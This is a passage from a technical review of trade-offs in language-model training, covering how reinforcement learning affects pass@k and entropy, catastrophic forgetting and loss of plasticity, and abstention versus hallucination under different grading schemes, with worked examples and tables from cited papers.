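On the similar problems, the first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by about 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. On MATH500, the model scored higher than its base version on both measures at step 150. Yue and colleagues also compared six training algorithms, all of which finished slightly above the base model's pass@256 on MATH500. Three of them (PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++) were slightly above it on the similar problems too. The general claim that base models do better with many attempts is therefore too strong. The paper's tables fit a narrower claim, that coverage falls when this kind of training goes on for too long.

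Lower entropy explains only part of the loss. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. A higher temperature also makes bad tokens more likely, so it doesn't selectively restore a method that training has suppressed. By contrast, a model distilled from the written reasoning of a stronger one, DeepSeek R1, scored well above its base version across the range of k.

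### Longer and better-designed training

Other researchers have kept models improving for much longer. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a team at NVIDIA started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 and trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. They skipped problems that the model always or never solved, loosened a limit on how fast rare tokens could gain probability, and added a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. When progress stalled, they replaced the reference with a copy of the current model, so the penalty no longer pulled the model back towards its original starting point.

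One-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Raising the temperature alone had only delayed entropy collapse. The results show that training need not stall early, but one-attempt accuracy doesn't measure whether the model now solves problems that its starting version would have missed in hundreds of attempts.

Two later papers make the stronger claim. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can take a model beyond its base version. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports broader coverage than GRPO from a method that tries random changes to a model's weights and moves towards those that score well. This method and GRPO pursue the same reward, so the difference in coverage must come from how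 they update the model. Verma (2026) defends the opposite view in a chapter called "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand", part of *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, an account of training runs on one or a few processors.

The two sides may partly disagree about what counts as a new capability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reserves "capability expansion" for problems that the base model could never solve, even with unlimited attempts. But as Yue and colleagues point out, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. Its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts, known as pass@256, is 2.5%. If training raises its success rate to 1% per attempt, its pass@256 becomes 92%. By the strict definition the model has only become more efficient,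 but anyone who can run 256 attempts can now expect to solve a problem that was previously out of reach.

### Raising accuracy without losing entropy

In November 2025, Jin, Gao and colleagues tested the entropy law in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and added a bonus for entropy whenever it fell below its starting level, increasing the bonus until entropy recovered.

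Entropy dipped, then returned to around its starting level, while accuracy kept rising. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 20.4% to 45.4%, compared with 45.0% under ordinary training. Final entropy was 0.31 with the bonus and 0.02 without it. Because the model made the whole gain in mathematics without losing much entropy, the law describes ordinary training rather than a loss of entropy that every method must incur.

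But the model with the entropy bonus did worse than the ordinary one on LiveCodeBench, a programming test that the mathematical training data did not cover, scoring 6.3% against 12.4%. Across the runs, the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy ranged from −0.89 on LiveCodeBench to +0.63 on a test of instruction-following, so a single curve can't describe the relationship on both tests.

Jin and colleagues also linked entropy collapse to overconfidence. Before training, the model gave its correct answers clearly higher probabilities than its incorrect ones. GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap. The researchers then varied only the weight on entropy. A negative weight, which speeds up the collapse, made the overconfidence worse, and larger positive weights made it milder. They call this miscalibration, but the narrower gap is closer to a loss of discrimination, the ability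 to tell likely successes from likely failures.

### Two remedies and their gains

One remedy changes the *clipping* in GRPO, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. The algorithm divides the token's new probability by its old one and stops rewarding further increases once the ratio passes 1.2. A token at 1% reaches that limit at 1.2%, while a token at 90% never reaches it because its probability would have to exceed 100%. The limit therefore restricts increases in the probability of rare successful tokens but not common ones.

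*Clip-higher* raises the limit, typically to 1.28. A 1% token that reached the limit in ten successive batches would rise to 6.2% under the old limit and 11.8% under the new one. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) confirmed this explanation by tracking individual tokens. In ordinary GRPO, updates that lower entropy outweigh updates that raise it, and clip-higher lets through more of the updates that raise it.

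The other remedy, *positive-advantage reweighting*, comes from Jin and colleagues. Rewarding a correct answer tends to lower entropy because it makes the answer's tokens more likely, and most of them were likely already. Penalising a wrong answer tends to raise entropy because it shifts probability from likely tokens to the alternatives. The method multiplies the updates from rewarded tokens by a weight between 0 and 1. In one version, the weight starts at 0 and, after each step, rises by 0.05 if entropy is above 0.2 or falls by 0.05 if it is below.

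These are some of their results, averaged over the five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training method | Final entropy | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Clip-higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Positive-advantage reweighting | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| Rewards only | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
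| Penalties only | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

The gains are small. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one more solved problem adds about 0.7 points to the five-benchmark average for pass@64, and the 1.9-point gain from reweighting equals about three such problems. The differences in pass@1 are even smaller. The gap between the last two rows is more informative, because training on rewards alone gave the lowest coverage in the table, while training on penalties alone kept it high. Ordinary GRPO beat the base model at 64 attempts here, unlike in most of the comparisons by Yue and colleagues, though it fell behind on MATH500 and Minerva.

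Cui and colleagues designed *Clip-Cov*, which leaves a random 0.02% of tokens out of each update, chosen from those with very high covariance. In their own tests, it raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.4% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 50.3% for a 32-billion-parameter model. A related method, KL-Cov, instead penalises changes to such tokens, and it raised the larger model's average to 52.2%. Clip-higher raised that average to 47.2% but became unstable later in training. Cui and colleagues suggest that the larger model gained more because it had learned more before reinforcement learning began.

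### Which part of the conflict is necessary

Accuracy and variety necessarily conflict only if no training method can raise one without lowering the other, given the same data and computation. Some loss of entropy is unavoidable, because the model has to stop giving wrong answers. Suppose it starts with 16 equally likely answers to a problem, four of them correct, so its entropy over whole answers is 2.77 nats. If it learns to choose evenly among the four correct answers, its entropy falls to 1.39, and if it settles on one of them, to 0. Accuracy is 100% in both cases, so the second half of the loss, from 1.39 to 0, does not improve accuracy.

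Ordinary training also tends to narrow the range of correct answers a model gives. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows this in a small simulation with three correct tokens, where GRPO settles on one of them even when all three start out equally likely. The model draws one token slightly more often by chance, training reinforces that token more, and its lead grows. The total probability of a correct answer stays high throughout. The reward is the same however the model divides its probability among correct answers, so it doesn't favor this collapse.

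*ReCo* (2026) adjusts GRPO to resist such concentration. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way finished with an entropy of 0.164, compared with 0.041 under GRPO. In the paper's two case studies, its solutions were more varied than those of the GRPO model, and they were correct about as often. But high entropy doesn't guarantee variety. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) examines flow-based generators, which turn random noise into finished samples. The noise schedule fixes their entropy, yet training still made their outputs more alike.

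More evidence of a flaw in the method comes from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which maximises the logarithm of the success rate p instead of p itself. An increase from 1% to 2% then counts for as much as one from 50% to 100%, so training keeps working on hard problems. The slope of ln p is also the slope of

pass@1 + ½ pass@2 + ⅓ pass@3 + …

so the method rewards success at one attempt and at many. It beat REINFORCE, an older algorithm that targets pass@1 directly, at pass@1. It also beat a method that targets pass@16 directly, both at 16 attempts and at every other number tested. The second method was therefore not on the frontier at all, and the first was not the best available even at its own target.

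Changing one setting of ordinary GRPO does produce something like a trade-off. When Jin and colleagues increased the number of updates per batch of answers from one to four, pass@1 rose from 44.1% to 45.0% and pass@64 fell from 74.4% to 71.3%. The fall in pass@64 doesn't matter to someone who can't check 64 answers, but it matters for further training, which depends on the rare successes.

Enough narrowing should eventually reduce accuracy at one attempt too. If eight equally common kinds of problem each need a different method, a perfect model needs all eight methods, even though it can be certain which one to use on each problem. A model that has kept only one will solve an eighth of the problems. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) generalises this into a lower bound on the variety of strategies that a given accuracy requires. It argues that continued narrowing eventually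 pushes variety below the bound, so accuracy must fall, though the proof assumes that the mix of strategies changes slowly during training.

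## Adaptability against stability

Developers train a language model in several rounds, first to predict text and later to follow instructions or improve at mathematics and programming. Every round changes the same weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, so later training can damage what the model learned earlier. Researchers call the ability to learn new things *plasticity* and the ability to retain old ones *stability*.

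The trade-off between adaptability and stability refers to two separate problems: interference between stored skills, and uncertainty about whether the world has changed. Extra capacity can remove only the interference.

### Two tasks that share a weight

Suppose a model's output is a single weight w. An old task requires an output of 0 and a new task requires 1. Setting w = 0.5 minimizes the total squared error but leaves an error of 0.5 on each task.

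If we now add an input c, which is 0 on the old task and 1 on the new one, and a second weight v, the output becomes w + v × c. With w = 0 and v = 1, the model is exactly right on both tasks. The extra weight alone would not be enough, because without c the model would give the same output on both tasks.

Even if a model has room for both skills, training may not use it. If both weights start at 0 and the model trains only on the new task, raising w helps as much as raising v, so ordinary training raises them together until each is 0.5. The model is then right on the new task but wrong by 0.5 on the old one, even though w = 0 and v = 1 would get both right. Training reaches that setting if the data also include examples of the old task.

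### Noise or a changed world

A learner with unlimited room still has to decide how much to trust its latest observation. A running average makes this decision with one number, the update rate α:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × observation

Suppose each observation carries noise with standard deviation σ, and the true value rises by d per step. In the long run, the noise in the estimate has variance σ²α/(2 − α), and the estimate lags behind the truth by d(1 − α)/α. The mean squared error is the noise variance plus the square of the lag. With σ = 1 and d = 0.1:

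| Update rate α | Noise variance | Lag | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

The best rate here is about 0.28, but it depends on how the true value changes. If the value never changes, a lower rate is always better in the long run. The best rate is about 0.6 if the value rises by 0.5 per step.

Steady drift is an easy case because a cleverer learner could notice the rise and correct for the lag. Suppose instead that the true value moves at random, in steps with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that both the steps and the noise follow a bell curve. Then no method can beat a running average with α of about 0.095, which is what the Kalman filter, a standard tool in navigation, settles into. Its mean squared error is about 0.095, and a larger learner could not reduce it. Halving the noise in the observations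 would cut the error to about 0.045.

When changes are sudden, another strategy is to average slowly and start again once the evidence of a change is strong enough. But a low threshold for starting again causes false alarms and a high one causes delays, much like the thresholds in Wald's test.

### From Grossberg to the elastic penalty

Stephen Grossberg named the *stability–plasticity dilemma*, the problem of learning quickly without erasing earlier memories. *Adaptive resonance theory* (Grossberg, 2013) presents his theory of that name as an account of how people can do this throughout life. In its models, a network compares each input with the categories it has stored. If one fits well enough, the network refines it. Otherwise, the network creates a new category and leaves the old ones unchanged. A setting called vigilance determines how close the fit must be, so someone still has to choose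 how readily the network treats an unusual input as new.

Ordinary neural networks have no built-in protection against new learning overwriting old. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums that involved adding one, and then on sums that involved adding two. As it learned the second set, it quickly lost the ability to do the first. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*, and many thought it was unavoidable in networks of this kind.

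Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, argued that it was avoidable. A large network usually has many settings of its weights that perform equally well on a task, so one that suits the new task probably lies close to the setting it found for the old one. Their method, *elastic weight consolidation*, looks for it by minimising

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − aᵢ)²

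L_new is the error on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and aᵢ is its value at the end of the old task. Fᵢ, which comes from the Fisher information, estimates how sharply the old task's error rises when that weight changes. The number λ sets how much the old task matters. The penalty for moving a weight away from its old value is therefore larger for weights that the old task depends on.

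In the two-weight example, F is 1 for w and 0 for v, because v had no effect while c was 0. The formula then gives w = 0 and v = 1 for any positive λ, with no error on either task. An equal penalty on both weights, with λ = 1, gives w = v = 1/3 and an error of 1/3 on each task. With only the single weight, the elastic penalty gives w = 1/(1 + λ), and λ only sets the point on the frontier between the tasks.

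Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same contrast in real networks. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels had been shuffled in a fixed way, then trained it on other shuffles. With ordinary training, the network soon lost accuracy on the earlier versions. Penalising changes to all weights equally preserved that accuracy but stopped the network from learning the new versions properly. With the elastic penalty, the network learned many versions in sequence and its errors grew only modestly.

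They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, with each game's score capped at 1, the level of human play. Without the penalty, the agents' total score across the ten games stayed below 1, while agents trained with it learned to play several games. These agents also benefited from being able to recognise which game they were playing and from having a few weights reserved for each game, which served the same purpose as the marker c.

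A replication under the same title, by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), confirmed that the penalty greatly reduces forgetting but found that it slightly slows learning of new tasks. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, calls the method infeasible for models with billions of parameters because it stores extra statistics for every weight. That argument is not conclusive, because Adam, the usual algorithm for adjusting weights, also stores two extra numbers per weight.

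### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also get worse at learning new things, even when it doesn't need to remember old ones. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* using ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They trained a network on one pair of categories after another, such as cats and houses, and tested it on each pair after training. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, so falling accuracy meant the network was learning less well.

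Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early pairs of image classes. By the 2,000th pair, they did little better than a linear network, which can't learn intermediate features, and some did worse. The preprint, *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports a drop from 89% to 77%.

In another experiment, the researchers added image categories five at a time until there were 100, and kept training on the old images so that forgetting could not explain the result. At first the network did better than one retrained from scratch at each stage. After 40 categories it fell behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

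The worst failure was in a simulated four-legged robot trained to walk by reinforcement learning. Its performance improved for about 3 million training steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million it failed in every episode. The floor and the robot stayed the same in that test, but a reinforcement learner generates its own data, so the data change whenever its behaviour does.

In the failing networks, weights kept growing, many units became almost permanently inactive, and the remaining units carried less varied information. The researchers' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, resets a tiny fraction of little-used units to random values at each step. It removed the loss of learning ability in the 100-category test and worked best on the pairs of photographs.

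Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting plasticity requires such random changes. Their results don't quite support this, because penalising large weights, without adding randomness, kept the network improving over at least 5,000 pairs. The penalty worked less well with the robot, where it made the weights so small that the agent could not commit to good behaviour.

A network whose units have stopped responding loses adaptability without gaining stability, and resetting those units moves the network back towards the best available trade-off between the two. Preventing this loss of plasticity and protecting old learning also require different methods. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that changing the function each unit computes reduced the loss of plasticity in game-playing agents but didn't stop new learning from interfering with old.

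There may also be a trade-off between a network's plasticity, or its ability to keep learning, and the range of relationships it can represent. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) found that deep networks made only of linear layers do not lose plasticity, but these networks can represent only linear relationships. It hypothesizes that a network must be nonlinear enough to learn rich features and linear enough to keep learning them.

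Dohare and colleagues did not test large language models, since a single training run can cost millions of dollars. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained language models with 100 million to one billion parameters. For the first half of training, some models were trained on English and others on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. For the second half, all of them were trained on text that was three-quarters English. At every size, the models that started on other text ended up worse at predicting English than those that started on English.

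Harwani and Zheng blame the early data for impairing later learning, but the amount of English in training is a simpler explanation. English made up 87.5% of all training for the models that started with it and 37.5% for the others. They consider each half of training long enough for learning to level off, but the largest model saw only about 1.4 bytes of text per parameter in total, which is very little. Their experiments with small image networks are better evidence. Networks that first memorised random labels did worse on the real task even after long training, and the effect almost disappeared in wide networks.

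### How far training moves the model

Some ways of teaching a model a new skill cause much more forgetting than others. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate written answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Because the results depend on training settings, they trained dozens of versions and compared each method's Pareto frontier, the best trade-offs it achieved between learning the new skill and keeping old abilities. As the new skill improved, old abilities fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning but barely changed with reinforcement learning.

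The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers to the *new* task had moved. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ P₀(y) × ln(P₀(y)/P(y))

where P₀(y) is the probability of answer y before training and P(y) its probability afterwards. In an invented example, X and Y are both correct answers, and training makes the model 99% accurate in three different ways.

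| Model | X | Y | Wrong | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Keeps the old balance of X and Y | 74.25% | 24.75% | 1% | 0.43 |
| Settles on X | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.90 |
| Imitates examples that all use Y | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.74 |

Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it already gives, so the model tends to stay close to where it started. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, it reaches the distribution closest to the original among those that earn full reward. In practice the model often narrows to one correct answer, as the entropy results showed, but usually to one that was already common. Imitation moves the model towards the examples it is given, however far they are from its original answers.

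KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. The researchers then found the set of correct labels closest to the image network's existing predictions and trained the network to imitate them. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning's advantage comes from the answers it teaches, and imitation can match it with well-chosen examples.

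Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less accurately. Even when scaled by the Fisher information, as in the elastic penalty, these changes explained only 58% of the variation in forgetting in the image experiment. This is a reason to constrain the model's outputs rather than its weights.

The relationship can't hold for every kind of training, though. In the two-weight example, the output on the new task moves from 0 to 1 while performance on the old task stays perfect. KL on the new task probably predicts forgetting when nothing else protects the old skills, as in these experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues also note that they can't explain the mechanism and have no results from frontier models.

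### Whether larger models forget less

*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) summarises several earlier studies in which larger pretrained models forgot less. One suggested reason is that a larger model's internal representations of different things overlap less. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), which covers models that control robots, notes that pretraining had reduced forgetting in language models too, but had not eliminated it.

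Other studies did not find that larger models forget less. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023) found that forgetting grew with size, up to 7 billion parameters. However, the larger models lost more because they started with higher scores and all the models fell to similar levels, close to guessing on some tests. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their imitation experiment on science questions with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger ones started with better general abilities but faced the same trade-off. *Forget About It* (2025) fine-tuned models of 3 and 11 billion parameters on one task after another, and found that a model's error on its first task rose to roughly that of a model that had never trained on it.

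*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. A language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. How much it forgets depends on how much of that capacity is unused and whether training encourages it to preserve what it has already learned.

One way to help a model keep old skills is to have it write text before new training begins, then penalise changes in its predictions on that text during training. This is a form of *replay*, which normally requires the old training data, but here the model's own text takes its place. In one experiment, a model with 2 million parameters learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and remainders one after another. It lost each skill as it learned the next under ordinary training, but kept all four with self-written replay.

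Spare capacity also affects how much a model forgets. Two models with 6 million parameters were trained mainly on English and then on Spanish. The one first trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish with replay without getting worse at English, while the one first trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. When Marek and colleagues trained models of different sizes to the same level of English, the larger ones forgot less.

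Replay had a bigger effect than size. It also allowed large updates with little forgetting, which eased a conflict with speed. Small updates cause less forgetting too, but halving their size roughly doubles the number of training steps. Replay did require extra computation, since in most runs each batch of new text came with a batch of replay text a quarter as large.

Most of these models were tiny, but one test used Meta's Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters. Training it on Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, lowered its scores on general-knowledge tests, and replay prevented almost all of the loss.

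The cost of running a model also affects the trade-off between stability and adaptability. Small models are cheap and fast to use, so developers often train them on enormous amounts of text, in some cases 60,000 tokens per parameter, but the models trained this way have the least room to learn anything more.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) measures forgetting in almost 30 ordinary released models by comparing them, question by question, with the versions they came from. Average scores can hide forgetting, since a model that loses 10% of its correct answers and gains as many new ones scores the same as before. The paper also subtracts the changes expected from guessing. If a model scores 70% on four-option questions before and after training, guessing accounts for 3 points of any apparent forgetting.

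They found mostly low to moderate forgetting, and somewhat less in larger models. Training on written reasoning brought large gains in mathematics and logic, while most of the losses were in knowledge and culture. Unlike Shenfeld and colleagues, they saw little difference between reinforcement learning and imitation. But they compared finished models from different developers, trained on different data, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of either method.

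Some of the errors they counted as forgetting may have other causes. Chance variation between runs also turns some right answers wrong, as in the comparisons of effort settings, and the correction for guessing does not account for this. Other models still had the knowledge but added irrelevant text to their answers. One trained on code, for example, could answer a question about an American president and then start writing a program.

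### Fast memory outside the weights

A model can also learn without changing its weights. In *in-context learning*, the prompt contains a few worked examples or a new rule, and the model can usually apply them at once. This overwrites nothing, but the model loses what it learned when the text leaves its context. Agents can keep notes for longer in *external memory*, such as files or a database that they can search.

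The division resembles one that James McClelland and colleagues proposed for the brain in 1995, in which one system records new experiences quickly and another absorbs them slowly. The Atari agents similarly kept recent play for each game in a separate buffer and learned from it repeatedly, while the elastic penalty protected the longer-lasting knowledge in their weights.

Storing a fact in a separate note avoids interference for the same reason that the marker c does, and it likewise requires the agent to recognise which note applies. If the agent searches under the wrong description, it will not find the fact. Everything the model uses must also fit into its context window. Software that drops or condenses old text to save space may lose a detail that matters later, as GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3 illustrated.

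Notes are also a poor way to keep a skill that takes long practice. The Verilog training set had about 200,000 examples, which at even 100 tokens each would be 20 million tokens for the model to reread in every new conversation. Training compresses what the examples have in common into the weights. A short summary in a file might preserve the rules of the language, but probably not fluency in it.

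Keeping a fast memory and a slow one side by side does not settle whether the world has changed. If the two memories are running averages with update rates of 0.9 and 0.1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives the gap between them a standard deviation of about 0.8, so a gap of 1 is weak evidence of change. Similarly, if an agent has ten old notes saying that a shop accepts returns within 30 days, and a customer now says that the limit is 14, the customer may be wrong or the notes may be out of date. The agent needs another observation, which it can get by opening the shop's current policy page.

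## Caution in answering: errors, abstention and refusal

An agent that can't look up a shop's policy has to answer from the information it already has or say that it isn't sure. Caution is the level of confidence a system requires before it answers. Raising that threshold reduces wrong answers but also makes the system withhold more right ones.

Caution differs from calibration and discrimination, which describe how good the confidence figures are. A hypothetical calibrated model is 95% confident on 40 of 100 questions, 70% on 30 and 20% on the other 30.

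| Confidence required | Answered | Right | Wrong | Errors among answers | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 65 | 35 | 35% | 0 |
| 70% | 70 | 59 | 11 | 16% | 6 |
| 95% | 40 | 38 | 2 | 5% | 27 |

A model that got the same 65 questions right but reported 65% confidence on all of them could only answer everything or nothing. Another model reports 99%, 90% and 60% on the three groups. It ranks the questions as well as the original model does, so it can reach the same three rows. But if a user requires at least 80% confidence, it gives the middle row, while the original model would give the bottom one. Discrimination determines which trade-offs are available here, and overconfidence gives the user the wrong one.

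### Chow's rejection rule

C. K. Chow worked out the best confidence threshold for machines that read printed characters in 1957, and analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. Suppose a wrong reading carries a penalty of 1, and rejecting the character, which leaves it for a clerk to read, carries a penalty of d. If the machine's best guess is right with probability p, the average penalty for guessing is 1 − p, so the machine should guess when p is above 1 − d. If the penalty for an error is ten times that for using the clerk's time, d is 0.1 and the machine needs 90% confidence.

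Chow's rule makes the fewest errors possible for a given number of rejections, if p is the true probability and all errors are equally bad. Unlike Wald's tester, Chow's machine can't take another observation when a case is uncertain.

The *risk–coverage curve* plots the error rate among answered questions against the share of questions answered. The table above gives three points on such a curve. The first abstentions lose the fewest right answers for each wrong answer avoided. Skipping the 30 least certain questions avoids 24 wrong answers and loses 6 right ones, while skipping the next 30 avoids only 9 wrong answers and loses 21 right ones.

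*Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention in language models, lists the area under this curve, which averages the error rate over all thresholds, among the common measures. That average depends on both a model's knowledge and its discrimination, meaning its ability to tell when it is wrong. A model with no discrimination has a flat curve at its overall error rate, so knowing more would improve its score even if its discrimination didn't improve.

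### Scoring with penalties

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed putting the threshold t into the instructions of a test. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model with confidence p can then expect

score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. This is Chow's rule with d = 1 − t. For a model that is 60% confident:

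| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

The first row shows ordinary grading. A wrong answer loses no points, so any guess with some chance of being right beats "I don't know", even a random guess at a birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for answering "I don't know". Of two models with the same knowledge, one that guesses when unsure will rank higher on all nine than one that doesn't. The researchers argue that competing on such tests leads developers to produce models that present guesses as fact, and that a few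 extra tests for hallucination (plausible false statements) won't outweigh the main leaderboards.

One proposal is for mainstream tests to state a confidence threshold, t, for answering each question. A model that is told t can adjust to it, so one model can be best at every threshold. If t is not stated, a model has to commit to one level of caution, and it will answer too readily on some tests and abstain too often on others.

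Reinforcement learning on checkable answers creates the same incentive to guess more directly. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that GRPO training on GSM8K's arithmetic problems gives zero reward to any response without the right number, so admitting ignorance earns no more than a wrong guess. The paper also notes that the proposed reform changes the training signal only where a benchmark doubles as training data.

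The argument about grading proves which strategy is best for a test-taker who cares only about the score. It doesn't measure how much leaderboards contribute to hallucination in real models. Kalai and colleagues also accept that the ideal penalty would depend on how much a mistake harms the particular user, and that grading answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" treats minor and serious errors the same.

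### What a calibrated model has to get wrong

In an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) traced some hallucinations to the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text and nobody grades its answers. They considered facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them appear only once. A standard estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, then puts the chance that the next such statement will be a new one at about 20%. A model that reproduces the statistics of the text must also make new birthday statements about 20% of the time. It has no way of knowing the right dates, and each person has 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of these statements will be false. In general,

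hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small terms

The small terms shrink as the training data grow and as false possibilities outnumber true ones.

"Calibration" here has the unusual meaning that a model generates each kind of statement about as often as it appears in real text. A model that outputs "I don't know" far more often than its training text does is not calibrated in this sense, even if its stated confidence is perfectly accurate. The theorem therefore doesn't show that being honest about confidence conflicts with being truthful.

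Kalai and Vempala assumed error-free training documents with at most one fact each, a model that writes without a prompt, and unseen statements that are on average equally likely to be true. The 2025 paper extended the result to prompts and to "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) notes that the bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough, unless a further assumption is made about the probabilities of unseen statements. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship and found that its coefficients varied a good deal with the model and the data, so they used it only as a qualitative guide. The bound also doesn't explain mistakes in arithmetic, which follows rules, or invented references to books that the training text mentions many times.

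Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is unavoidable only for models with no training beyond text prediction. A program that answers questions using a database of answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else, never gives a false answer.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) claims to prove that every computable model must hallucinate. One of its proofs lists all the models and defines the correct answers so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second model is wrong on the second, and so on. This shows that no model can answer every question correctly. It doesn't show that every model must give false answers, because the proof counts any output other than the right answer as a hallucination, even "I don't know". A program that answers only from a database of known answers can avoid false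 answers, but it leaves most questions unanswered, which makes it useless for most purposes.

### Giving up wrong answers and keeping right ones

*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the 2025 paper, compares two of the company's smaller reasoning models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions that each have one right answer. The last column follows from the others.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among answers |
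|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

The older o4-mini ranks above the newer model on an accuracy leaderboard, but a penalty of just over 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse the order. With a penalty of 1 point, o4-mini would score −51 and the newer model −4, both below the 0 they would get by never answering.

If o4-mini had abstained at random as often as its successor, it would have answered only about 12% of the questions correctly. The newer model answered 22% correctly, which suggests that it abstained mostly where it would have been wrong. But the two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of caution.

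Experiments that retrain a single model give cleaner evidence. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before training. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the short factual questions in PopQA, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Abstaining at random would not have changed its accuracy. The model lost less than 15% of its right answers.

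*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a less successful case, in which researchers rewarded two small models for answering "I don't know" to medical multiple-choice questions and varied the size of the reward. When the reward rose from the lowest setting to the next, Granite-3.3-2B went from never abstaining to abstaining on 7% of questions. Its right answers fell by 2.7 points and its wrong answers by 4.4, whereas abstaining at random would have lowered each by about 3.5. At a higher reward, it abstained on every question. Qwen-3-4B did better. Its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3% when it abstained on 41% of questions, though it too lost accuracy.

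On open-ended questions, the same reward had little effect. The models hardly ever output "I don't know" before training, so there was almost nothing to reinforce.

### Results on a test that penalises errors

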